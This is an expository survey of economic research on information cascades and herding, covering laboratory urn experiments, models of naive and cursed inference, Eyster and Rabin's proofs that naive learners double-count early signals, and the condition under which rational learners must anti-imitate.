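*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) recreated the restaurant queue with two urns in place of the two restaurants. Two thirds of the balls in urn A were of one kind, and two thirds of those in urn B were of the other kind. The experimenters picked an urn at random and kept the choice secret. Six people then took turns guessing which urn it was. Each privately saw one ball from the urn before announcing a guess to the others, and earned money if the guess was correct.

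The ball is a private signal that is right two times in three, so a cascade should start once one urn leads by two guesses, as in the restaurant queue. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the periods in which they could. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later compared some of these data with their own in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007). In the paper's 2004 draft, they count 45 sequences of six guesses. A cascade formed and lasted to the sixth person in 64% of these sequences, and formed but then broke in another 27%. People went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it.

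People who join a cascade might be reasoning well or badly. For example, a rational person and a naive one might both see an unbroken run of guesses for A and draw a ball that favors B. The naive person thinks that each earlier guesser relied only on their own ball.

| Guesses for A so far | Rational belief in A | Naive belief in A | Guess of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | B (indifferent) |
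| 2 | 67% | 67% | A |
| 3 | 67% | 80% | A |
| 5 | 67% | 94% | A |
| 10 | 67% | 99.8% | A |

The rational and the naive person soon hold very different beliefs, but their guesses are the same in every row. Eyster and Rabin complained in 2010 that most experiments had this design, which cannot distinguish the two however much data it produces. It is better at detecting people who follow others too little, because they go against a majority that both would join.

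### Limited reasoning

The level-k model can describe such people. Someone at level 0 chooses at random, and someone at each higher level makes the best choice assuming that everyone else is one level below her. In the urn experiment, a person at level 1 thinks that the others are guessing at random, so she learns nothing from their guesses and always follows her own ball, as a fully cursed person would. A person at level 2 thinks that everyone else follows their own ball, which is naive inference. A person at level 3 thinks that the others are naive. Naive people make the same guesses as rational ones in this experiment, so she draws the correct conclusion from their guesses. Levels 2 and 3 therefore make the same guesses, and the experiment can only distinguish level 1 from the other two.

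Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, added a stage in which people decided whether to get a signal at all. If signals cost money, no rational person after the first should buy one. The second person is right two times in three if she copies the first guess, and a signal cannot improve her chances. If it agrees with the first guess, she makes the same guess anyway. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and she might as well copy. A person at level 1 would still buy a signal if the price were low enough, because she sees no information in the first guess.

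According to Eyster and Rabin, the types that Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated included people who neglect the information in others' choices and people who resemble naive imitators. The latter were the most common type. In a related 2005 paper, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that longer cascades were more stable, as naive inference implies.

### Mistakes that carry information

Quantal response equilibrium, in which people make random errors and allow for those of others, explains the stability of long cascades differently. In the version that Goeree and colleagues used, a person who believes with probability π that A is right guesses A with probability

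1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

The parameter λ measures how closely people respond to the stakes. If λ is 0, they guess at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always making the better guess. Goeree and colleagues estimated a λ of 6.12 from their experiments. At that value, someone who is 67% sure of A guesses A 88% of the time, and someone who is 80% sure does so 97.5% of the time.

Errors slow learning at first, because a guess no longer reveals a signal for certain, but they also keep learning from stopping. The results below come from applying the formula step by step, with signals that are right two times in three.

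| Guesses so far | Public odds on A | Chance that a person with a signal for B guesses A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 12% |
| A | 1.69 | 37% |
| A, A | 2.27 | 60% |
| A, A, A | 2.67 | 71% |
| A, A, A, B | 1.44 | 27% |

In the 1992 theory, the third guess for A would reveal nothing. In this model it raises the odds from 2.27 to 2.67, because someone with a signal for B would have been less likely to make it. A guess for B is stronger evidence, because someone whose own signal favors B loses less on average by going against the crowd and is therefore more likely to do it. Goeree and colleagues proved that the public belief in this model eventually converges to the truth.

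They tested the model at Caltech and UCLA with queues of 20 or 40 people. Signals were right either five times in nine or two times in three. Under the 1992 theory, nearly all 322 sequences should have produced a single cascade that lasted to the end, but only 25 did. With the weaker signals and 40 people, none of the 56 sequences did. People formed a cascade, broke it and formed another, between three and eight times per sequence on average, a pattern that Anderson and Holt's six-person queues had been too short to show.

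When someone broke a cascade, her private signal contradicted it 84% of the time, so the break was good evidence for everyone who chose after her. Wrong cascades that broke gave way to correct ones about 21% of the time, while correct cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones, though in two sequences everyone guessed wrong. Stronger signals made cascades much more durable. In one extra session, where signals were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade.

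The guesses made just after a break could in principle distinguish rational people from naive ones. If five people guess A and the sixth guesses B, a naive person sees a lead of four for A and stays with the crowd even if her own signal is for B. A rational person with a signal for B, who infers from the break that the sixth person had one too, is indifferent and may follow her own signal. In the sessions with the stronger signals, people in this position followed their own signal 67% of the time in queues of 20, but only 32% of the time in queues of 40, where cascades had lasted more than twice as long on average. Naive people would be more likely to stay with the crowd after longer runs, but so would people in a quantal response equilibrium, because they treat every guess in the run as a little more evidence.

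Random errors alone did not fit the data well. The model implies that half of the people who are exactly indifferent follow their own signals, but 85% did. Goeree and colleagues therefore extended the model so that people could count their own signal as α signals. The best-fitting α was 2.46, so a signal that should have doubled the odds multiplied them by 5.5. They describe this as neglect of the base rate, here the public belief, but add that it could also represent overconfidence.

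In the cognitive hierarchy model, a close relative of the level-k model, people at each level believe that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. Because that mixture includes people who guess at random, people at higher levels discount the choices they see. Combined with random errors, this model fitted the data nearly as well as the one with α. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people lean towards their own signals, but much weaker evidence about why they do so.

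We also can't tell from a run of identical guesses whether the people in it were in a cascade or only in a herd. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment to separate the two. Signals could take any value within a range, and before seeing her own, each person stated how high it would have to be for her to choose A. A person who sets this cutoff at the bottom of the range will choose A whatever her signal, so she is in a cascade. If she sets it slightly higher, she will almost always choose A, but a very low signal would still change her mind. The cutoff also measures how far the earlier choices have moved her, whereas a guess about an urn shows only which urn she thinks is more likely.

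### When following others pays

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 urn experiments to test whether people followed others when doing so would have earned them more money. The test required no model of how people reason.

For every situation that arose, Weizsäcker calculated how often people would have been right if they had gone against their own signals, and compared this with how often they actually went against them. For example, some people in one experiment saw two guesses for A and then drew a ball for B. If A was the right urn in 60% of these cases, guessing A against their own signal would have been right 60% of the time. This figure reflects how the earlier guessers behaved, including their mistakes. People with rational expectations, meaning correct beliefs about how others behave, should go against their signals when the figure exceeds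 50%.

They switched much later, going against their own signal, on average, only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, they did so only 44% of the time. In Weizsäcker's 2008 draft, their earnings in these situations were 53% of what was possible, hardly more than tossing a coin would have earned them.

In their comment on this study, *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) objected to how Weizsäcker had calculated the payoffs. Participants knew how likely each urn was and how reliable the signals were. But in a limited number of rounds, chance might make urn A come up 55% of the time instead of 50%, or make signals more accurate than participants had been told. Weizsäcker's figures included these chance deviations, which participants could not have foreseen. In four of the experimental conditions,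 the figures implied that the first person to guess should go against her own signal, which is never a good idea.

In the 2012 draft of the comment, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied Weizsäcker's method to imaginary people who make random errors but have correct expectations, and who therefore switch at exactly 50%. These people appeared to switch at 66% when their errors were large and at 56% when the errors were small. The method could therefore indicate a failure of rational expectations even when expectations were correct.

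They then recalculated the payoffs from the true probabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the experiments that Weizsäcker had studied.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right at which people go against their own signal half the time | 68% | 61% |
| Share who follow others when they should | 44% | 60% |

The corrected data still reject rational expectations. People followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was the better choice, but followed others 60% of the time when that was better. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues nevertheless judged people to be moderately successful at learning from others, because when following others was better, they earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would earn 75% as much as the best choice if the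 best choice is right two times in three. The losses are small mainly because following others rarely offers a large advantage in these experiments.

Pooling many small experiments also has a drawback, since each situation occurs only a few times in most of them. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012) ran a single experiment with almost 20,000 decisions and reported hardly any bias towards people's own signals. The bias is therefore well established as an average over many experiments, but its strength varies.

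### Competing explanations

Several mistakes, and one motive that isn't a mistake, can keep people from following others. Suppose a person has seen two guesses for A and has a signal for B. The rational belief in A is 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, which is where Weizsäcker's average person switched to following others. Each of the mistakes, and the motive, can make her exactly indifferent between guessing A and guessing B.

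| Explanation | What makes her indifferent |
|---|---|
| Cursedness | χ = 0.5 |
| Overconfidence | She counts her own signal twice |
| Expected errors | She thinks that 49% of guesses are coin tosses |
| Altruism | She would give up a third of the prize to inform the people behind her |

Her guess is the same in all four cases, so an experimenter can tell the explanations apart only in situations where they have different consequences.

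Eyster and Rabin observed that overconfidence should already be visible in the beliefs of the first person to choose, who would be too sure of her own signal. Cursedness would not distort her beliefs, because it affects only what people infer from others. In 2010, Eyster and Rabin thought cursedness was the more likely explanation. They knew of no evidence that people generally consider their own random draws better than identical draws by others. They also thought the argument over how people weigh their own signals against everyone else's was a distraction, because how people weigh the signals of different predecessors matters more in the long run. A person can give others' signals too little weight overall and still count the earliest ones several times.

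The third explanation is that people expect others to make more errors than they really do. Goeree and colleagues tested it by estimating one λ for people's own guesses and another for the guesses they expect from others. The estimates were 6.32 and 4.48, so people did seem to expect too many errors from others. But once the model also allowed people to give their own signals extra weight, letting the two λs differ barely improved the fit.

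A person who makes no error may still follow her own signal instead of the majority, because she cares about the people behind her and wants them to learn from it. March and Ziegelmeyer developed this idea in *Altruistic Observational Learning* (2020). On this account, the last person in a queue has no reason to go against the majority, because nobody is left to learn from her.

De Filippis, Guarino, Jehiel and Kitagawa (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, found that people gave their own signal too much weight when it contradicted their earlier belief, but about the weight Bayes' rule requires when it agreed. People stated the earlier belief after seeing a predecessor's prediction, and then stated another after seeing their own signal. One interpretation is that a contradictory signal makes people doubt that the predecessor knew what she was doing. In urn experiments,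 people have to choose between following others and following their own signal only when the two disagree, so this asymmetry would look like a general reluctance to follow.

Foroughifar (2021), in *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, removed most of these complications by having people learn from one source at a time. In one part of the experiment, a participant saw a ball from an unknown box and guessed which box it came from. In the other part, she saw only the guess of a neighbor who had seen such a ball. If both people are rational, the guess is as informative as the ball, but participants neglected the guess more. Altruism cannot explain this, because the neighbors had taken part separately and had nothing to gain.

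Two variations suggest the cause. When a computer replaced the neighbor and participants knew the simple rule it used to turn balls into guesses, the neglect fell significantly. When participants saw the neighbor's ball as well as the guess, learning from the neighbor no longer differed significantly from learning alone. Foroughifar concluded that people were unsure how others turn information into choices. This supports explanations based on inference, such as cursedness or expected errors, and suggests that people would use others' signals properly if they could see them.

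### Signals in plain view

A larger set of experiments contradicts that suggestion. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) found that people give less weight to other people's signals even when they see those signals directly.

The task was always to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. The number was equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16. Participants guessed after seeing two sets of random draws, each of one, five or nine balls, and earned less the further they were from the truth. Conlon and colleagues measured how much the guess rose for each extra red ball (net of white ones) in each set. Someone who made the best use of the draws would raise her guess by about 0.72 per extra red ball.

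The first experiment, in Chennai in 2019, had 500 participants. Each participant made both sets of draws in one round, while their partner made the second set in others. The partners evenly split the payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither had a reason to mislead or ignore the other.

| How the participant learned the second set of draws | Rise in guess per extra red ball |
|---|---|
| She made the draws herself | 0.52 |
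| She talked to the partner who made them | 0.24 |
| The experimenter told her what the partner drew | 0.07 |
| The experimenter told her, and she then talked to the partner | 0.28 |

Participants who had to learn their partner's draws through conversation responded 54% less to them than to their own. The conversations lasted 48 seconds on average, and partners shared some information in 83% of them. Information lost in conversation does not seem to explain the gap, because participants almost ignored their partner's draws even when the experimenter reported them exactly. A participant's expected earnings rose by 3.31 rupees with an extra draw of her own, but by only 0.57 rupees with an extra draw by a partner she could talk to.

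The second experiment removed more of the possible reasons for discounting a partner's draws. Conlon and colleagues planned to recruit 800 people in Chennai, but the pandemic stopped the experiment in March 2020 after 292. In one condition, the two partners sat side by side and watched each other draw balls from the urn. No one had to trust a report, and both sets of draws appeared one ball at a time, in random order. Participants responded 41% less to their partner's draws than to their own. The gap was 53% when the experimenter reported the partner's draws before participants made their own. In two other conditions it was about 40% but not statistically significant, which may be due to the small sample. Raising the payments by half did not reduce the gap.

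The third experiment took place online in 2022 with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain. Half saw their own draws first and half saw their partner's first. The neglect was much smaller but clearly present. Participants responded 17% less to a partner's draws than to their own when they read a summary of the partner's draws, and 19% less when they watched the same animation that showed their own. Doubling the stakes made no difference, and neither did telling participants that the partner would not be guessing, which should have removed any sense of competition.

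Most participants were unaware of the bias. When Conlon and colleagues asked, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but they responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Forgetting did not fully explain the bias, since participants who later recalled both sets perfectly still showed a 9% gap, although this was only marginally significant.

People seem to neglect others' information more when they make their own draws themselves. Participants in the online experiment normally clicked a button to draw each of their own balls. In one condition they only watched, so the two sets of draws differed only in their label. The gap then shrank to 4%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Estimates from a more detailed model of the guesses still showed some neglect in this condition, but significantly less than when people clicked. Conlon and colleagues suggest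 that people pay more attention to information they produce themselves.

This may also reconcile the results with Foroughifar's. Participants in that study saw a randomly selected ball and did not combine it with a ball of their own, so they had less reason to favor one source over another. In the long queues that Goeree and colleagues studied, by contrast, each person clicked on a ball to reveal its color.

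This bias differs from cursedness, which distorts only what people infer from others' choices. Cursed equilibrium implies that a person who can see others' signals uses them as well as she uses her own, yet participants who watched their partner draw balls still gave those draws too little weight. Expecting others to make errors doesn't explain this, because the participants saw the draws directly and didn't have to rely on their partner's guesses. Altruism doesn't explain it either, because nobody was learning from the participants' final guesses. Publishing the evidence behind people's choices would cure cursedness, but people who discount evidence because others gathered it would discount the published evidence too.

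In an ordinary urn experiment, either mistake can produce the same guess. An internet experiment by Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) included a condition in which people saw their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. Conlon and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that people still gave their own signal more weight than someone else's. However, people always received their own signal last, which might explain the extra weight.

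How much this bias contributes to the reluctance to follow others depends on its size. If a person gives each of two others' signals a weight w relative to her own, the two together outweigh hers when w is above one half. In the online experiment, w was about 0.7 under the more detailed model, so the bias alone would not keep such a person from following two others. Among the partners who sat side by side in Chennai, w was about 0.4, so it would take three signals to outweigh a person's own. For participants like those online, a refusal to follow two others would need another explanation, and the obvious candidate is a failure to infer signals from choices.

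## Naive inference and confident wrong herds: the model of 2010

People who do infer signals from others' choices can still go wrong if they forget that those others were also watching people choose. Eyster and Rabin modeled this mistake in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010). A naive diner in their model understands that everyone ahead of her had reasons for their choices, but she treats each choice as if it were based only on that person's private signal.

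Eyster and Rabin call this best response trailing naive inference, or BRTNI. A best response is the choice that is best for someone given her beliefs about others. They assume that the naive diner never considers how the people ahead of her formed their beliefs, not that she thinks those people were too foolish to learn from one another. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) describes the same naive person as someone who acts as if nobody before her had seen anyone else choose.

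### One step up from cursedness

A naive diner makes the choice that would be best if everyone ahead of her were fully cursed and so followed their own signals. Eyster and Rabin (2008) put this in terms of χ in *Naive Herding*, an earlier version of the paper. A naive person has a χ of 0 but responds to others as if their χ were 1.

Unlike cursed equilibrium, the definition does not require people to forecast correctly how often others take each action. In the queue, such forecasts would not change what a diner does.

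In the queue, as in the urn experiments, full cursedness matches level 1 of the level-k model and naive inference matches level 2. In other settings they can differ, because people at level 1 expect others to act at random. Eyster and Rabin (2009), in *Rational and Naive Herding*, imagine diners in London's West End who can see which restaurant the person ahead enters but not how he behaves inside. Nobody wants to behave badly, but the next diner would enjoy watching someone misbehave more than any meal. A level-1 diner follows the person ahead whatever her signal, because she expects an even chance that he will misbehave. A level-2 diner expects others to follow in this way, so she infers nothing from their choices and follows her own signal. In a cursed equilibrium, diners know that nobody misbehaves and follow their own signals. A naive diner expects others to do the same, so she treats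 each person's choice as revealing that person's signal and joins the herd.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) draws a similar contrast for games in general. A level-k model's predictions depend on its assumptions about level 0, while a theory built on cursed responses needs no such assumption.

### How wrong a Bayesian can be

Eyster and Rabin first work out how often any Bayesian learner can be confident and wrong. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better. When a Bayesian is at least 99% sure of A, A is better at least 99% of the time, so there is at most one wrong case for every 99 right ones. The right cases occur only when A is better, which is half the time, so the wrong cases can fill at most 1/99 of the other half. If B is better, the chance that she is at least 99% sure of A is therefore at most 1/99.

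The general proof has the same steps. Let π be the initial probability that A is better, and let E be the event that the learner's information makes her at least q sure of A. Bayes' rule then requires

P(E if B is better) / P(E if A is better) ≤ [π / (1−π)] × [(1−q) / q]

The probability in the denominator cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side is also an upper limit on P(E if B is better). The argument requires no assumption about the signals, the available choices or who sees whom.

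The limit becomes tighter when people have more options. Suppose that the strongest signal for B leaves a person 5% sure of A, and that people choose from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For a herd to settle on 1, the public belief must be strong enough that even a person with that signal would still choose 1. The chance of a wrong herd is at most 5.3% with two options, 1.8% with three and 1.1% with four.

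Naive diners break the Bayesian limit even in the simplest queue, where they make the same choices as rational diners but become more confident with each choice they see. If signals are right two-thirds of the time, a naive diner who has seen ten choices of A is over 99.9% sure that A is better before she looks at her own signal. When B is better, naive diners become this sure of A in one queue in five.

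In *Learning to Unlearn*, Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié (2025) let people pay to learn how to interpret the queue correctly. They prove that a wrong cascade then ends with probability one if this education stays valuable and educated people go against the crowd often enough. In the simplest queue, even a rational diner joins the cascade, so an educated diner could break it only with a private signal that is right at least 80% of the time.

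### How early signals multiply

In Eyster and Rabin's main model, rational people in a queue are sure to learn the truth. Each diner states the probability that A is better, as in Lee's model, so she reveals her exact belief. Signals can also be arbitrarily strong, which Smith and Sørensen had shown is enough for rational people to learn the truth even with only two choices.

Let λ₁ be the amount that the first diner's signal adds to the log odds on A, λ₂ the amount that the second diner's signal adds, and so on. The first diner's stated log odds are λ₁. The second adds her own signal and states λ₁ + λ₂, which is correct. A rational third diner would ignore the first statement, because the second already includes it. A naive third diner takes the two statements for two separate signals and adds both to her own:

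λ₁ + (λ₁ + λ₂) + λ₃ = 2λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃

The fourth diner adds up three statements and her own signal, which gives 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄. In general, let Pₜ be the public log odds for diner t. She states Pₜ + λₜ. The next diner has seen everything that diner t saw, as well as this statement, so her public log odds are

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + (Pₜ + λₜ) = 2Pₜ + λₜ

The public log odds double with each diner before the new signal is added. Each diner gives their own signal a weight of 1 and the earlier signals, from latest to first, weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when all the weights should be 1. From the second diner onwards, the first signal has as much weight as all the later ones together.

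Suppose the first signal has log odds of −2, or odds of 4 to 1 in favor of B, and every later signal has log odds of +0.5, which alone would make a diner 59% sure of A.

| Diner | Rational log odds | Rational belief in A | Naive log odds | Naive belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 20% | −2 | 20% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 26% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 3 | −1 | 33% | −3 | 11% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 41% | −6 | 1.5% |
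| 5 | 0 | 50% | −12 | 0.02% |
| 6 | +0.5 | 59% | −24 | 0.000006% |

The sixth rational diner thinks A is more likely to be better, and those after her grow steadily surer. From the third naive diner on, each is more convinced of B than the one before, even though her own signal favors A. The sixth naive diner would change her mind only if her signal favored A by odds of more than 23 million to 1. More signals of +0.5 will never change naive diners' minds, because all of them together count only as much as one first signal of +0.5.

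Double counting may seem to be the opposite of cursedness, since one makes people infer too much from others and the other too little. But a person can make both mistakes. Suppose that each naive diner gives every statement she sees only half weight, so that the second diner states ½λ₁ + λ₂. The fourth diner then states

1.125λ₁ + 0.75λ₂ + 0.5λ₃ + λ₄

She gives the second and third signals less weight than her own, so an experimenter could find that she neglects her predecessors. But she gives the first signal more than twice the weight of the third, and this imbalance grows as the queue gets longer.

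### Why the crowd does not recover

Eyster and Rabin prove that the crowd may never recover, even though every diner brings a new signal and some signals are extremely strong. When B is better, for any confidence level short of certainty, there is still a positive probability that every diner in an endless queue states a belief in A above that level.

For the proof, let R be the log odds that correspond to this level, and suppose that the first signal is misleading and has log odds of at least 3R. If the second signal is above −2R, the third diner's public log odds are above 2 × 3R − 2R = 4R. If the third signal is above −3R, the fourth diner's are above 2 × 4R − 3R = 5R. As long as each diner t's signal is above −tR, every stated belief stays above R. Breaking the run therefore takes a stronger signal for B at each turn, and the chance that diner t gets one strong enough is at most a constant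 divided by t². These chances have a finite sum, so there is a positive probability that no diner's signal ever breaks the run.

A rational public belief never drifts in a predictable direction, because people would already have adjusted for any expected change. But when diners are naive, a public belief that favors A tends to strengthen, because later diners will count the same evidence again.

Proposition 4 of the paper says that naive diners always become certain of one restaurant or the other. The proof divides the public log odds by the power of 2 at which they grow:

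Pₜ / 2ᵗ⁻¹ = λ₁/2 + λ₂/4 + λ₃/8 + … + λₜ₋₁/2ᵗ⁻¹

As the queue grows, the sum on the right approaches a number V. If V is positive, the public log odds rise without limit, and if it is negative, they fall without limit. In the example above, V is −0.75. Beliefs could remain uncertain only if V were exactly zero.

Eyster and Rabin ruled this out by arguing that the sum can equal zero for only finitely many diners. Sánchez Peña (2026) pointed out in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* that this argument has a gap, because a sequence such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 can converge to zero without ever equaling it. Sánchez Peña repaired the proof by separating the first signal from the rest. V is zero only if λ₁/2 exactly cancels the sum of all the later terms. The first signal is independent of the others and has a continuous distribution, so the probability of this is zero. Sánchez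 Peña also corrected a minor misuse of an inequality in the same proof, and the proposition still holds.

Naive beliefs usually become extreme within a few diners. In the rare cases when they don't, a crowd that stays moderately confident for long enough is probably wrong (Proposition 5). Suppose that each of the first eight diners states a belief in A between 67% and 89%, or log odds between 1 and 3. The fifth diner has seen four such statements, so her public log odds are at least 4. To end up at 3 or below, she must have a signal of −1 or lower. By the same reasoning, the eight signals can be no higher than 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, respectively. Their sum is at most −4, so the true odds are at least 16 to 1 in favor of B.

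The result requires the whole run to be moderate. In simulations for the 2008 version, Eyster and Rabin required only that the seventeenth person moderately favor one state. That state was the true one 49% of the time.

### How often it happens and what it costs

Eyster and Rabin simulated the queue to estimate how often naive crowds go wrong. Each diner's signal s lies between 0 and 1, with density 2s if A is better and 2−2s if B is better. The table shows how often diners become very confident when A is better.

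| Diner | Rational, at least 95% sure of B | Naive, at least 95% sure of B | Rational, over 95% sure of A | Naive, over 95% sure of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 49% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7.4% | 72% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 94% | 89% |

For the first few diners, naive inference increases confidence in both right and wrong answers. By the tenth diner, almost all naive diners have made up their minds, and about 11% of them are sure of the wrong restaurant. A Bayesian could be this confident and wrong at most 5.3% of the time. The share of rational diners who are wrong is far smaller and still falling.

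The 11% figure depends on the signals. In the 2008 version, Eyster and Rabin constructed a case in which naive people almost always go wrong when B is better. People can choose A, B, or a middle option for the undecided. Almost everyone receives a signal that carries no information, and the few informative signals are either very weak evidence for A or somewhat stronger evidence for B. Suppose that 99% of the informative signals are for A if A is better, and 98% if B is better. The first person with an informative signal will almost certainly choose A. Those behind her copy, and naive people count each copy as one more weak signal for A. After about 70 copies, even someone with a signal for B chooses A. If informative signals are rare enough, most of those 70 people had no information. When B is better, naive people end up certain of A about 98% of the time, while rational people settle on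 A only about one time in six.

Watching others can therefore leave naive people worse off than if they had seen nobody, which cannot happen to rational people on average. Whether it does depends on how heavily overconfidence is penalized. In the long run, naive diners in the simulated queue state a belief of either 0 or 1 and are wrong about one time in nine. If the loss is the squared distance from the truth, they lose about 1/9 on average, which is still better than the 1/6 they would lose by using only their own signals. If the loss is the fourth power of the distance, they still lose about 1/9, but they would lose only 1/16 if they ignored both the queue and their own signals and always answered ½.

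The harm is greater when the same people choose repeatedly. Suppose three friends take turns choosing, and each gets a fresh signal every time. Any one of them could learn the truth for certain by ignoring the other two. Yet if they are naive, there is a positive probability that all three become certain of the wrong restaurant. Each thinks the others' latest statements reflect only their own signals, so she adds both statements to all her own signals. She avoids some double counting because she remembers what went into her own earlier choices. In the fifth choice, for example, the first signal counts six times instead of eight. In the long run, each signal has about 1.6 times the weight of the next, instead of twice, but that is still enough for a few early signals to mislead the group forever.

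Naive inference can also stop people from gathering evidence. In another example from the 2008 version, the better option changes from time to time, and each person can pay to find out which one is currently better. People see what their predecessors chose but not whether they paid. Suppose the chance of a change between one person and the next is 1%, and checking costs 10% of the value of a correct choice. Rational people copy the first person's choice eleven times, and then someone checks again. A naive person thinks the person just ahead of her has checked, so she is 99% sure that copying is right and never pays to check. After a hundred people have copied the first, the choice is right only 57% of the time.

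### Exceptions and limits

The 2009 version includes an exception in which naive people learn perfectly. If each diner sees only the person immediately ahead of her, she adds one statement to her own signal, and that statement already includes every earlier signal exactly once. Her belief is therefore correct, even though she is wrong about where her predecessor's belief came from. If diners see two predecessors, they double count signals again, and wrong herds become possible.

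Naive people also learn the truth if there is a positive probability of a signal that reveals it completely. Someone will eventually receive such a signal and state a belief of exactly 0 or 1, which no amount of double counting can outweigh. In the main model, signals can come arbitrarily close to certainty, but the probability of a fully revealing one is zero. Repetition alone does not persuade a naive diner. If everyone has read the same restaurant review and has no private information, she knows that she can learn nothing new from their choices.

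Larger groups make wrong herds less common when there are only two possible states. With two people choosing at a time, the share of wrong herds in Eyster and Rabin's simulation falls from 11% to 8%. With very large groups, the first group's signals together reveal the true state, and the second group learns it. But *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning* (Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin, 2022) shows that with more than two states, later groups can unlearn what an earlier one knew. Suppose that project A is worth either 10 or 7 and project B either 8 or 0, and that the true values are 10 and 8. Large groups of investors choose in turn, and each sees only what the group before it did. In the first group, a modest majority chooses A. The second group correctly infers the values from the size of that majority, so everyone in it chooses A. The third group assumes that all these people relied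 on private signals alone. The best explanation for such agreement is the largest possible gap between the projects, so the third group concludes that B is worth nothing, even though no early signal misled anyone.

Partial cursedness limits how confident naive people can become, but they can still be wrong. The 2009 version combines the two mistakes in a queue where people choose A or B. The public belief in A can never exceed 1 − χ/2, which is 80% if χ is 0.4. At that point a diner goes to B only if her own signal alone would make her less than 20% sure of A. With the signals used in the simulation, this happens 36% of the time when B is better. The other 64% of diners still go to A, so A's lead tends to grow and may never shrink back. With these signals, the public belief can settle at its limit in favor of the worse option whenever χ is below about 0.59.

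Naive people can become certain of the wrong restaurant even if only every tenth person is naive and the rest are rational or fully cursed. The fully cursed people follow their own signals forever. The rational people learn the truth if they know which of their predecessors are naive, though Eyster and Rabin call this assumption implausible.

If a hundred people in a row state a belief close to 100%, a thoughtful naive person might eventually doubt that they all relied on their own signals, because private signals would vary much more. Eyster and Rabin acknowledged in 2008 that such doubts could weaken their results. The doubts are less likely to arise if people are also partly cursed and choose only between A and B, because some of them then keep going against the majority and the queue looks more like what a naive person expects.

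## Why rational people must sometimes move against those they observe: the results of 2014

Naive diners count the same information more than once, because they add up beliefs that already include one another. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2014) shows how a rational person avoids this mistake. In most settings other than a single queue, she must move against some of the people she observes, which means that the more strongly they favor restaurant A, the less confident she should be that it is the better restaurant.

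### Four diners

Suppose again that each diner states the probability that A is better. Amy goes first and has only her own signal. Ben and Cara each hear Amy's statement, but not each other's. Dana hears all three. In log odds,

Amy's statement = Amy's signal

Ben's statement = Amy's signal + Ben's signal

Cara's statement = Amy's signal + Cara's signal

Dana wants to count each signal once. If she adds Ben's statement to Cara's, she counts Amy's signal twice, so she has to subtract it once:

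Dana's statement = Ben's statement + Cara's statement − Amy's statement + Dana's signal

Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation. With Ben's and Cara's statements held fixed, Dana moves against Amy's statement to remove evidence she has already counted through theirs.

In the table, only Amy's statement changes. Ben and Cara are each 67% sure of A (log odds of +1), and Dana's own signal of +0.5 would by itself make her 59% sure of A.

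| Amy's belief in A | Dana's rational belief in A | Dana's belief in A if she adds up all three statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 67% | 74% | 92% |
| 80% | 59% | 96% |
| 89% | 41% | 98% |
| 94% | 26% | 99% |

When Amy is 89% sure, her signal is +3. Ben and Cara heard this and still ended up at only +1, so each must have had a signal of −2. With Dana's own signal of +0.5, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5. Dana concludes that B is probably better, although her own signal and everyone she observed favor A.

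If Dana cannot hear Amy, she has to guess how much of the agreement between Ben and Cara comes from Amy, and subtract that guess. Eyster and Rabin give the example of a tourist who sees locals queueing outside a café and later finds that the local newspaper gave it three stars, its top rating. If the locals read the newspaper and share her tastes, a better review than she expected should lower her opinion of the café. The review explains more of the queue, so the locals' own experience must have been less favorable than she had thought.

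### The general condition

The same subtraction arises whenever four people observe one another in the same pattern as these diners. Two of them have observed a common predecessor, directly or through others, but neither has observed the other, even indirectly. The fourth directly observes all three. Eyster and Rabin's 2013 version of *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* calls this arrangement a shield. It proves that if everyone can extract all the relevant information from what she observes, rational people anti-imitate someone if and only if the setting contains a shield. Everyone can extract that information if anyone in Dana's position can always see the common predecessor too.

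Dana can learn Ben's signal only from Ben and Cara's only from Cara, so she must give both statements full weight. Both statements also include Amy's signal, so Dana can avoid counting it twice only by putting a negative weight on Amy's own statement. The result also applies when people make no observable choices, as when friends truthfully tell one another what they believe.

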